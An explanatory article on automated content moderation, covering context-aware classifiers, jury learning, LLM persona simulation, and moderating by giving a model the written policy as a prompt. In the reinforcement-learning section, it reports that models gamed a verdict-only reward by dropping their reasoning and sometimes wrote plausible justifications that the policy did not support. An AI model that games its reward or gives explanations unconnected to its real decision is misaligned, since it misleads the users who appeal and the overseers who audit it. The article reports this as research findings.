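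Software can also lose a post's meaning before the post reaches the classifier. Many systems first cut words down to their roots. English words have few endings, but a Tamil root can take thousands of forms. One common tool turns a Tamil word for nipples, frequent in sexual harassment, into the word for "sprout", which the classifier ignores. Quechua researchers complained that companies train models on old Bible translations and colonial-era texts, which are little help in recognizing how people insult each other online today.

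The interviews can't show how often these errors happen. Several of the models the interviewees criticised, such as multilingual BERT, are old, and current language models may read these languages much better. The interviewees' complaint that companies underfund annotation in less profitable regions is harder to dismiss, because companies would still need people who can check a better model's decisions in Tamil or Quechua.

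### Does accuracy rise when models get the context?

Adding context to older classifiers gave mixed results, according to the review in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025). In some tests, adding earlier comments or the title of a news article raised F1 (a combined score for precision and recall, from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100) by two to six points. In others, the extra context made no difference or made performance worse.

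*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test on reclaimed slurs, a competition in which 19 teams built systems to recognise reclaimed uses of LGBTQ-related words in tweets and other posts. For Italian and Spanish, teams could enter one version that used only the tweet and another that also used the author's biography. The version with the biography did worse in 15 of the 24 pairs that the organisers compared. The largest improvement was about 0.03 in F1, and the largest drop was 0.15.

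The teams blamed irrelevant text in the biographies. Many contained phrases like "Music lover", and the author of the Spanish tweet about waking up gay gave only a profession and a Colombian city. Biographies also had little to add, at least in Italian, because the words alone often indicated whether a use was reclaimed. The word "trans" appeared in a non-reclaimed sense in 451 of 456 cases, while some forms of another word appeared only in reclaimed uses. The result is therefore weak evidence about harder cases, where the words are ambiguous. It also doesn't show what the strongest current models could do with a biography, because most of the systems were small models.

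Suvarna and colleagues tested conversations instead, by having GPT-4o write comments before and after existing posts and asking annotators to judge the posts again. Every model they tested was less accurate on these posts than on the full test set. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 64.2% on them and 67.9% overall. Posts with a conversation around them were harder to judge, but this doesn't show that the context misled the models, because the conversation also changed some of the annotators' verdicts. The invented comments may also not resemble real ones.

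Using 1.25 million comments from news sites, Yue and Vance (2026) found in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that language models mistake talking to someone for attacking them. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small current model, flagged 12% of the harmless comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models in the study flagged comments with "you" too often.

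Replies naturally say "you", so showing the model the comment that a reply answers ought to help. It seems to help people. Raters who saw the earlier comment called 1.2% of replies toxic, while the original raters, who saw each reply alone, had called 7.2% toxic. (The two groups were different people, so context may not explain the whole drop.)

Haiku did not improve in the same way. Yue and Vance measured how the share of comments flagged as toxic changed with each further level of replies. Without the earlier comment, Haiku's share rose 1.3 percentage points more per level than the raters' share. With it, the difference grew to 1.6 points. The difference was about 2 points when the researchers compared Haiku with raters who had also seen the earlier comment, so giving the model the same context as the raters did not make its judgments match theirs.

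### The privacy cost of knowing the speaker

Tedeschini and Fasulo tried to extract more information from biographies. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to guess, from each author's tweet and biography, whether the author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community or was close to it. The answer was yes for about 40% of authors. They trained a second model to reproduce these guesses and combined it with a hate-speech model. The combined system did no better than a standard one, with F1 scores of 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67.

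The second model matched DeepSeek's guesses 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish, but nobody checked the guesses against what the posts' authors would say about themselves. Suppose a platform bans a slur but exempts members of one group. If 40 of every 100 people who post the slur are members, and the platform guesses correctly 75% of the time for both members and outsiders, it would exempt 30 members and 15 outsiders. A third of the exempted people would be outsiders, and ten members would still be subject to the ban.

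Even if every guess were correct, this method could harm users. A platform that applied it to everyone would hold a list of users who are probably gay, most of whom never agreed to be on it. A leak or a government demand could expose them. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the problems of privacy, consent and stereotyping. They used the guesses only for training and did not publish results about individuals. Chance and colleagues reject predicting authors' identity for moderation altogether, because it supports surveillance. One of their interviewees distrusted how platforms use profiles after losing a Facebook Marketplace account over the word "trans" in their biography.

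Platforms could let users declare their group membership instead of guessing it, but a list of members would still exist, and an abuser could make the same declaration. Experiments so far show little gain from biographies, so the thread and the local meaning of words look like better first investments, and neither requires guessing anyone's sexuality or race.

### Disagreements that survive

More context can even increase disagreement. Suppose annotators see a slur without knowing who wrote it. Half assume the author belongs to the group it targets, and half assume the author is an outsider. If 90% would report the post from an outsider and 40% would report it from a member, then 65% vote to report it, and two annotators picked at random disagree 46% of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35). If the platform tells everyone that the author is an outsider, disagreement falls to 18%. If it tells them that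 the author is a member, disagreement rises to 48%, because annotators are more evenly divided on whether to report a member's post.

Something similar may have happened when Suvarna and colleagues added conversations. Disagreement between members and outsiders fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for posts about the other six groups.

The study of reclaimed slurs comes closer to separating missing facts from differences in judgment, because its annotators were told what to assume about the author. Even when all of them assumed the author belonged to the group, alpha for the decision to report was only 0.17 to 0.20. They still had to guess at tone and audience, and some of those guesses mattered. A sentence of explanation could have settled one disagreement over a post that mentioned a "lemonade moment", which one annotator took as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought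 was nonsense.

More context would not have helped one trans interviewee, who considered how removing a slur affects different people. Removal might spare someone who finds the word painful but harm people who use it about themselves. The interviewee understood both sides and still had no answer, saying, "I don't know what a better world would be like."

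## Can a classifier predict what different people would decide?

Developers of a standard classifier reduce the annotators' votes on each post to one label, so the classifier already favors one side of a dispute when a new post arrives. They could instead keep the votes separate, train a model to predict how each annotator would judge a new post, and then decide how to combine the predictions. Researchers call this approach perspectivist. It lets a forum change whose judgments count without paying for new labels, though it doesn't settle the disagreements.

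### One output per annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) tested a simple classifier of this kind on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three labels per post and 4,800 per annotator. The model has a large shared part, which turns a post into a list of numbers, and 18 small final layers that each predict one annotator's label. Each final layer learns only from its annotator's labels, while the shared part learns from all of them.

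A majority vote of the 18 predictions matched the annotators' actual majority better than a standard classifier did, with an F1 score of 59.5 versus 57.3. Its precision was higher (59% versus 50%), but its recall was lower (60% versus 69%). Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that this is because majority labels are inconsistent. Two posts containing the same insult can get opposite labels if one goes to three strict annotators and the other to three lenient ones. One person's labels are more consistent and so easier to learn.

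This design needs many labels from each person. It did worse than the standard classifier on four out of six emotions in a set of labelled Reddit posts, where some of the 82 annotators had contributed fewer than 100 labels. A shortage of labels may also explain why separate outputs did so badly on disputed posts for Muhumuza and colleagues, whose 106 annotators can't have labelled more than about 570 posts each on average. To get round this problem, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and gives each group one output. In its tests, this did better than both majority labels and a separate model for each annotator.

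### How jury learning works

Most people in Kumar and colleagues' dataset rated only about 20 comments, far too few to train a separate output for each person. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) therefore borrows a method from film recommendation, which predicts a viewer's opinion partly from the opinions of people with similar tastes.

The model combines three lists of numbers, which represent the text of the comment, the individual annotator, and the groups the annotator belongs to, such as gender, race and political affiliation. Training adjusts all three to bring the predicted rating as close as possible to the one the annotator gave, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The group numbers draw on every member's ratings, and the individual numbers capture how one annotator differs from the rest.

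The operator then describes who should fill each of 12 jury seats, for instance "a conservative" or "a Black woman". For each new comment, the program picks annotators from the dataset who fit the descriptions, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 randomly drawn juries and takes the median of their averages as the verdict, so a few unusual jurors or bad predictions make little difference. A comment counts as toxic if the verdict is 1 or more.

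Suppose that the model predicts an average rating of 2.0 for the Harbour Party post from the party's own voters and 0.6 from everyone else. The party's voters are 20% of the forum's annotators, so a jury that reflected the annotators would have about two of them. Its average would be (2 × 2.0 + 10 × 0.6) ÷ 12 = 0.83, and the post would stay up. With four Harbour Party voters the average is 1.07, and the post comes down. Individual jurors differ from their group's average, so some of the 100 juries will go the other way. If the standard deviation of individual ratings is 0.9, the results are roughly these:

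| Harbour Party seats | Average rating | Verdict | Juries that go the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | Stays up | 26% |
| 3 | 0.95 | Stays up | 42% |
| 4 | 1.07 | Comes down | 40% |
| 6 | 1.30 | Comes down | 12% |

The software can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. In this example, the jury starts with two Harbour Party voters, and giving that party's voters two more seats would be enough. Operators can also vary the jury by post, for example by reserving four seats for women when a comment appears under an article about women's rights.

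The way the program combines the ratings matters as much as how many seats each group gets. Gordon and colleagues average the ratings when the task is to give a score, but count votes when it is to choose a category. Only averaging lets a minority prevail by objecting strongly enough. Suppose that each juror rates the post exactly at their group's average and votes to remove anything rated 1 or higher. Four Harbour Party voters would then lose by eight votes to four, and they would need seven seats to win.

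### Accuracy, and the juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 comments that were not in its training data. Its predictions differed from each annotator's actual rating by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone, was off by 0.90. A version given annotators' groups but not their individual identities was off by 0.81, so less than a third of the improvement came from group membership. The gain was largest for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65, compared with 0.87 to 0.60 for White annotators. No model could reduce the error to zero, because annotators sometimes contradict themselves.

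The dataset had no comments with 12 ratings, so the researchers used 550 comments with ten ratings each and treated each comment's ten annotators as a jury. The model's predicted average rating was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. This comparison tests whether the model can reproduce the average of ten separate survey answers. Ten people who discussed the comment might have reached a different verdict.

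To see what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit and asked them to fill the 12 seats of a jury for an imaginary platform. The researchers could analyse 16 of the juries. Compared with the annotators behind the standard classifier, who were 74% White, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members, though very few of the annotators were non-binary. Thirteen moderators said they had aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten had favoured groups that the sample comments attacked.

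On average, the moderators' juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed about the affected comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest. But the comparison changed both the model and the mix of annotators. Some decisions may have flipped because jury learning predicts ratings more accurately, and running it with the original mix would have shown how many. The 13.6% is therefore weak evidence of how much the moderators' choice of jurors mattered.

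### Whether demographics help

Predicting how individual people would decide has since become an established research task. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) review more than 110 works and find that the most successful models, like jury learning, share information between annotators without treating them as interchangeable. Newer models increasingly predict the full distribution of answers a population would give. In the competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), 11 of the 15 teams tried to predict individual annotators' labels, though on tasks such as detecting irony and sarcasm rather than moderation. At least two teams put an annotator's past labels into a language model's prompt.

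Jury learning has had mixed results in later tests. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, compared it on five datasets with their own model, which learns which of its sub-networks to use for each kind of annotator. Jury learning often came second, but it did much worse on the comments from Kumar and colleagues, the dataset its inventors had used to develop it. Only 40% of the annotators in that dataset overlapped between training and testing, compared with at least 85% for the other four, so jury learning often had to predict the ratings of people it had not been trained on.

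In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual annotators' ratings of offensiveness, politeness and three other qualities. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both. For annotators whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and the ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no further difference. Neither demographics nor ID numbers improved predictions for annotators who were not in the training data.

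Demographics did little to help predict what new people would decide, but they did help with people the model had already seen, apparently because it used their traits to identify them as individuals. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the gains were largest for people whose combination of traits nobody else shared, and that there was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. Part of what jury learning gained from group membership may have the same explanation, since its dataset has 2,535 combinations of traits for about 17,000 people. However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which demographics helped and identification numbers did worse than the text alone.

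Operators could describe jurors by their values instead. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a short description of a person's values based on some of their ratings. A second model used the description to predict that person's other ratings. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. Demographics added little, except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. Grouping people by these descriptions also predicted their ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. A forum could then reserve seats for people who prioritize free speech and people who prioritize preventing harm, which is closer to what they disagree about.

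### Stereotypes

Reserving a seat for "a Black woman" can lead people to assume that Black women think alike. Statisticians call inferring one person's views from a group's average an ecological fallacy. The risk is greatest when an operator replaces the annotators with a language model told to answer as a member of the group.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared the answers of 23 models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, to ratings from real annotators. Without any instruction about identity, the models' answers were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Asking the models to answer as a particular kind of person should have corrected this, but for offensiveness it made matters worse in the models trained to follow instructions.

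On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 higher than the average annotator, but instructing the models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost identical to the average, yet instructing the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. These instructions helped larger models no more than smaller ones, although the study didn't include the strongest current systems.

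Jury learning is less exposed to this problem because it bases its predictions on ratings from individual people. Two Black women on the same jury can disagree, and the interface shows where each juror falls within their group's range. But the operator still chooses seats by group, and someone who sees only the final verdict can't see that range.

### Small groups

Seats for small groups are hard to fill. The test data contained 9,087 White annotators but only 54 who were Hispanic, male and conservative. For a group this small, the model relies more on everyone else's ratings, and its predictions may erase what is distinctive about the group. Gordon and colleagues designed the software to reject seats for which it has too few annotators and advise the operator to collect more data. They had to drop about 4% of the moderators' seats for this reason.

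Collecting more data costs money, so a language model could be used to supply the missing ratings. Xu and colleagues tried this and found that the best way to mix real and artificial ratings varied from one dataset to another. The case for artificial ratings is stronger when the aim is to estimate a group's average opinion. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate the percentage of women, men or non-binary people who would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the opinions of at least 50 members of each group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers.

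A model can predict a group's opinion about as well as four of its members and still be far off. Suppose that 40% of women find a comment toxic. As an estimate of that share, one woman's yes-or-no answer has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the average of four women's answers has 0.06. A model that is always wrong by 25 percentage points has a squared error of 0.0625, about the same as the four women. Running the model again doesn't help, because it makes the same error each time, but a panel of 24 women would reduce the expected squared error to 0.01.

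In a second dataset, Amin and colleagues also found that the estimates were less accurate for more specific groups and generally less accurate for less common ones, which are the groups where a forum would need them most. People were better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. These results are compatible with those of Occhipinti and colleagues, since a model can predict a group's average better than a few volunteers can and still produce a caricature of the group when prompted to answer as a member.

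### Predicted people and consulted people

Predicting what someone would say, even accurately, is different from asking them. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four language models from 2023 with 3,200 people. When the models answered open questions as non-binary people or people with impaired vision, their answers often resembled what outsiders imagined these groups would say. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

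Wang and colleagues found no such effect when the models labelled comments for toxicity, so for moderation their moral argument matters more than their measurements. They write that outsiders have long spoken for disabled people, and that as a result the medical treatment relatives wanted for autistic people took priority over the acceptance and adjustments autistic people preferred. A platform that simulates a group's opinion could repeat this pattern even if the simulation were accurate.

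Jury learning at least uses ratings from actual members of the group. No forum could assemble 12 people for every post, so the realistic alternative is usually a classifier trained on majority labels, which ignores dissenters. These are good reasons to replace such a classifier with jury learning, but not to replace consultation with it. The jurors are modelled on people who rated a few comments for a research project, and they can't ask what the Harbour Party stands for, listen to one another or refuse to serve. Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame for decisions that are still its responsibility. Amin and colleagues accept that when the stakes are high, the people affected may need to decide for themselves, even if a model would estimate their average opinion more accurately.

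### Who fills the seats

Jury learning requires somebody to choose the jury but doesn't specify who should do it, or how to choose well. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They reply that every classifier has a jury, usually whoever labeled the data, and that their method makes the choice visible. They want platforms to publish the jury's composition and let the public try out other juries. They compare this to a US trial, where one side can object if the other removes jurors on improper grounds. Openness also puts annotators' privacy at risk, because a system that allocates jury seats by sexual orientation has to store that information, and an attacker might recover it.

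Publication would give the town forum something specific to argue about, such as whether Harbour Party voters should have two seats or four, but it wouldn't settle which number is right. A jury that mirrored the US population would have at most one lesbian, gay or bisexual member, whereas the simulations by Chen and Lee imply that these users would need about five of the 12 seats to be as well protected as everyone else. Choosing between these juries means choosing between equal influence and more equal protection, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't settle that choice. Researchers have mostly avoided the question. Xu and Jurgens find that studies of these models usually report how results differ between groups without saying which differences would be unfair.

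The forum would also have to publish how it combines the ratings. With four Harbour Party voters on the jury, the forum removes the post if it averages the ratings but keeps it if it counts votes.

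## What happens when a language model is given the written rules?

Under policy-as-prompt, the operator gives a language model the written moderation policy with each post and asks it to apply the policy. The standard therefore comes from the policy's text, whereas jury learning takes it from people's labels and lets the operator change whose judgments count.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe the model's input, q, as an instruction, the policy and the post joined into one text. The model assigns a probability to the answer "violation", and the platform acts on the post if

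P(violation | q) ≥ τ,

where τ is the threshold. The policy is part of q, so editing one sentence of it can change this probability for every later post, although the model itself stays the same.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a classifier trained on labelled examples "never actually sees the safety policy". When the policy changes, somebody has to collect new labels and retrain the classifier, and Palla and colleagues note that relabelling the old examples is often impractical. They also see an advantage in labels, because a few annotators' misunderstandings tend to average out among thousands of labelled posts, whereas a badly worded sentence in a prompt affects every decision that depends on it.

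### One word, two verdicts

Suppose that the town forum gives a language model this rule:

"Remove posts that demean people for their political views."

Whether the rule covers "Harbour Party voters are parasites. Run them out of town" depends on what "demean" means. One moderator proposes adding "A post demeans people if it likens them to animals, pests or disease." With that sentence in the prompt, the post is a violation. Another moderator proposes "A post demeans people if it singles out a private individual for ridicule. Insults aimed at a party's supporters in general do not count." With that definition, the post stays up. A separate rule would deal with threats. Both proposals are reasonable, since the first targets dehumanizing language and the second protects rough political argument. The forum can switch between them in a minute, without new labels.

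OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the open-source safety group ROOST, recommends that a policy prompt contain an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and short examples of both. It advises writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", state which rule takes precedence when rules conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. Early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, worked best.

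Real policies are much longer. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. The guide suggests compressing each category of a long policy to 300 to 600 tokens. Whoever compresses it makes policy by deciding which exceptions to leave out.

### Small changes in wording

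Palla and colleagues describe five challenges for platforms that adopt the method. Policy staff must turn rules written for people into text that a model will interpret as they intended, and they can check this only indirectly, by comparing the model's decisions with human ones. Changes in format can alter decisions even when the meaning stays the same. Platforms may drift towards rules that models handle easily instead of rules that suit their users. Policy experts and engineers have to learn parts of each other's jobs. Finally, when a decision is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the policy's wording, the model or the interaction between them.

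Researchers tested the effect of format on 2,115 playlist requests that moderators at a music platform had labelled. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating", using a short description of each category. The researchers then rewrote the descriptions in several styles. A version with headings and bullet points gave the highest accuracy, and a wordy version gave the lowest. A version with altered punctuation averaged 78.90% and a concise version 78.97%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.631). Yet the model classified some requests differently under these two versions.

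Two equally accurate prompts can still disagree often. If each is wrong on 21% of requests, they might make identical mistakes and never disagree, or they might make mistakes on entirely different requests and disagree 42% of the time. A platform that looked only at average accuracy would consider the two prompts interchangeable, even though the choice between them would decide whether some users' posts stayed up.

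Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because the rewritten descriptions differed slightly in meaning. The original hate policy covered "praising, supporting, or calling for violence", while the concise version covered "endorsing or advocating" it. Larger models were less sensitive to style, but even for the most capable ones tested, accuracy on hate was about five points higher with a version written for human annotators than with the bullet points, though the two versions did almost equally well on average. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

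### Accuracy under several policies at once

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download and run, trained to apply whatever policy a developer supplies and to write out their reasoning. The main test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) supplied several policies together. The larger model labelled 46.3% of the texts correctly under all of them, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal moderation model. The model from which OpenAI developed the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 32.5%, so the extra training made a large difference.

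The measure is strict because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. If a model were equally accurate on every policy and its errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean it labeled each policy correctly 92.6% of the time with ten policies, or 85.7% with five. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the score can't be converted into accuracy per policy. On an older OpenAI dataset tested in the usual way, gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 82.9% and gpt-5-thinking 79.8%. On a set of chatbot queries, gpt-5-thinking was slightly ahead.

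OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. Rereading a policy for each post also takes a lot of time and computing power, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that its reasoning model will check. A post that these classifiers miss is never compared with the written policy, so the labels used to train them still partly determine the outcome.

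### Exceptions, conditions and unfamiliar terms

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, built a harder test with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. For each conversation, a model received a policy and had to list exactly the rules the conversation broke. At the easiest level, the policy had about 16 separate rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29 rules. The hardest level expressed such rules in an invented vocabulary that the policy itself defined. The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard both on the whole policy at once and on one rule at a time, with the parts of the policy related to that rule already picked out.

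| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The score of gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 38.6% to 2.0% and recovered when the model handled rules one at a time, which suggests that it could apply individual rules fairly well but couldn't combine them. GPT-5.5's fall from 54.0% to 35.3% is less informative, because getting 29 rules right is harder than getting 16 right. If errors are independent, both scores correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule. GPT-5.5's score with invented vocabulary corresponds to about 94%, so that level was harder even allowing for the number of rules.

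Zhang and colleagues traced many errors to models matching words without checking who had said them or why. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated the chatbot as endorsing a claim that it had quoted or denied. Models also applied exceptions too readily because one phrase looked relevant. These faults are serious in moderation, where people often quote abuse to complain about it.

Language models wrote the conversations, the policies and the answer key. Human experts agreed with the key more than 90% of the time on the cases they checked, but any remaining errors in the key have a larger effect on a measure that requires a perfect list. Both models in the table are older than the best current ones. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason raised its scores most at the two harder levels, so newer models probably do better.

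### A test on real posts

Majumdar and colleagues compared several language models with Bluesky's own moderation system. They gave the models all or part of Bluesky's policy and tested them on 4,000 real posts that the researchers had labelled themselves. On 1,000 posts drawn at random, of which 2.7% were violations, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's system.

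With a precision of 0.55 and recall of 0.67, Gemini would flag about 33 of 1,000 random posts containing 27 violations, and 18 of those flagged would be violations. Bluesky's system would flag about three, all of them violations. Gemini would therefore catch 15 more violations but wrongly flag 15 harmless posts. It is the better choice only if the operator considers a wrongful flag no worse than a missed violation. All these figures are rough because so few of the random posts were violations.

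Models whose prompts contained only the names and short definitions of Bluesky's labels flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules about what falls under each label roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. These rules ran to thousands of words, so the advice to stay under 600 tokens may not hold for newer models.

Majumdar and colleagues also report that 95 to 96% of verdicts stayed the same whatever the level of detail. The few that changed could still make a large difference to how many people are moderated. For example, a model that cuts its flags from 8% of posts to 4% changes only 4% of its verdicts but halves the number of people whose posts it acts on.

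### Training models to follow policies

Developers can train a model to follow policies better in general. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a fairly small model on policies that contradict one another. Memorizing one definition of hate speech fails on such examples, so the model has to use the definition in the prompt. They report that CoPE was at least as accurate as much larger models in seven areas, including hate speech and harassment. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, make a similar claim for a model a third of that size. But when Majumdar and colleagues gave Shieldstral the Bluesky policy, it flagged 34% of the random posts, and only 7% of the flagged posts were violations. Older classifiers showed a similar drop between purpose-built tests and an ordinary feed.

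Liu and colleagues, at Meta, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. For each post, the model writes several answers, each with its reasoning and a verdict. A program gives every answer a reward, R, and compares it with the others in the group:

advantage = (R − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of four answers matches the expert's label and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that post. This may help explain why training on 61 posts on which the model's own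 answers had varied improved it as much as training on all 677.

When the reward depended on the verdict alone, the model learned to skip the reasoning, and its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Liu and colleagues therefore averaged four rewards, for a correct verdict, the required format, an explanation of suitable length, and sound reasoning, scored by another language model or by people. On one task, F1 rose from 0.49 with only the verdict and format rewards to 0.61 with all four for one model, and from 0.47 to 0.60 for another. The margins of error overlap, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

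The reduction in labels needed was larger. Models trained by reinforcement on a few hundred examples often matched models trained to copy tens of thousands of labels. Expert reviewers at Meta train for months and then produce only a few hundred labels a week, so needing fewer labels could let a platform have a new model much sooner after changing its policy.

Reasoning also makes thresholds harder to use. Once a model has written "this is a violation" in its reasoning, the probability that it ends with the same verdict is close to 1, so a threshold of 0.75 has almost the same effect as one of 0.5. Liu and colleagues partly restored intermediate scores by having the model reason several times and averaging the probabilities. If seven of ten attempts ended in "violation", the score would be about 0.7.

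This training again depends on gold labels, because the reward for a correct verdict measures agreement with experts' labels. OpenAI similarly rewarded Safety Reasoner for matching experts' judgments. A forum that writes its own rule for such a model is relying on a general skill at applying rules that the model learned from other people's decisions. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes taught models to write plausible reasons for the expected label even when the policy did not support them. A user who receives such an explanation may appeal against a reason that played no part in the decision.

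### What fills the gaps in a rule

No written rule fully specifies how to apply it. The town forum might define "demean" as likening people to animals, pests or disease, but this leaves unclear whether the rule covers "parasite", which is also an old insult for someone who lives off other people's work. If the forum added that figures of speech count, it would then have to decide about "sheep" and "dinosaurs", which people also use for voters they disagree with. Each clarification adds words that also need interpreting, and where the rules don't decide a case, the model's decision depends on associations it learned in training.

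Those associations can even outweigh the written rules. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy so that the correct verdict became "safe", and ran the models again. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. Its accuracy also fell by seven points when the researchers changed the order of the rules. These models are far smaller than the best current ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about those, but the test is useful for any operator to run before trusting that a model follows the forum's policy rather than its learned associations about harm. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) includes a similar test that changes the policy while keeping the same image.

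Different models also fill the same gap differently. Majumdar and colleagues asked two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to quote the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their verdicts. When the models agreed, they mostly relied on the same rules. When one called a post rude and the other called it safe, Gemma tended to quote the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. Gemma labelled a crude sexual insult to Christ as intolerance towards Christians, while Qwen labelled it as rudeness. Two of the researchers then judged which verdicts were better. Their agreement was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 (a measure on the same scale as alpha). On posts that one model had called rude and the other safe, they preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. A better model would not remove this disagreement, because two careful readers of the policy also disagreed.

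Past decisions can fill some gaps, much as precedents do in law. Majumdar and colleagues replaced the policy with short label definitions, ten posts that Bluesky had already moderated for each label and ten safe posts. Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with the written policy, but the extra material nearly tripled the cost of running it. Models did best with typical examples of each violation. They did much worse with the moderated posts most similar to the new one, which led them to flag too much. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a library of labelled cases that staff can edit when a policy changes, without rewriting a prompt or retraining a model. Precedents reduce the problem of interpretation but don't remove it, because somebody must still decide which old case a new post resembles.

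Human moderators face the same gaps. Chakrabarti and colleagues, two of whom run a moderation company, write that large platforms mostly don't let frontline reviewers use discretion. Policy teams try to write black-and-white rules, add to them as new cases come up, and have reviewers pass the hardest posts to someone else. On such platforms, a model replaces people who were already supposed to follow the text as literally as possible. But reviewers can complain when a rule confuses them, and disagreements between them show that it is unclear. A single model may apply one doubtful reading to every post without anybody noticing.

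### What a community could lose

The objection is stronger for communities that moderate themselves. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that moderation is part of how a community governs itself. Volunteers on a forum discuss hard cases, learn from one another what members will tolerate, and rewrite the rules as attitudes change. If a model handles those cases, the volunteers get less practice and lose the knowledge that made them good at writing rules. They may also start wording the rules to prevent the model's mistakes. How the community's norms develop would then depend partly on what the current model can apply.

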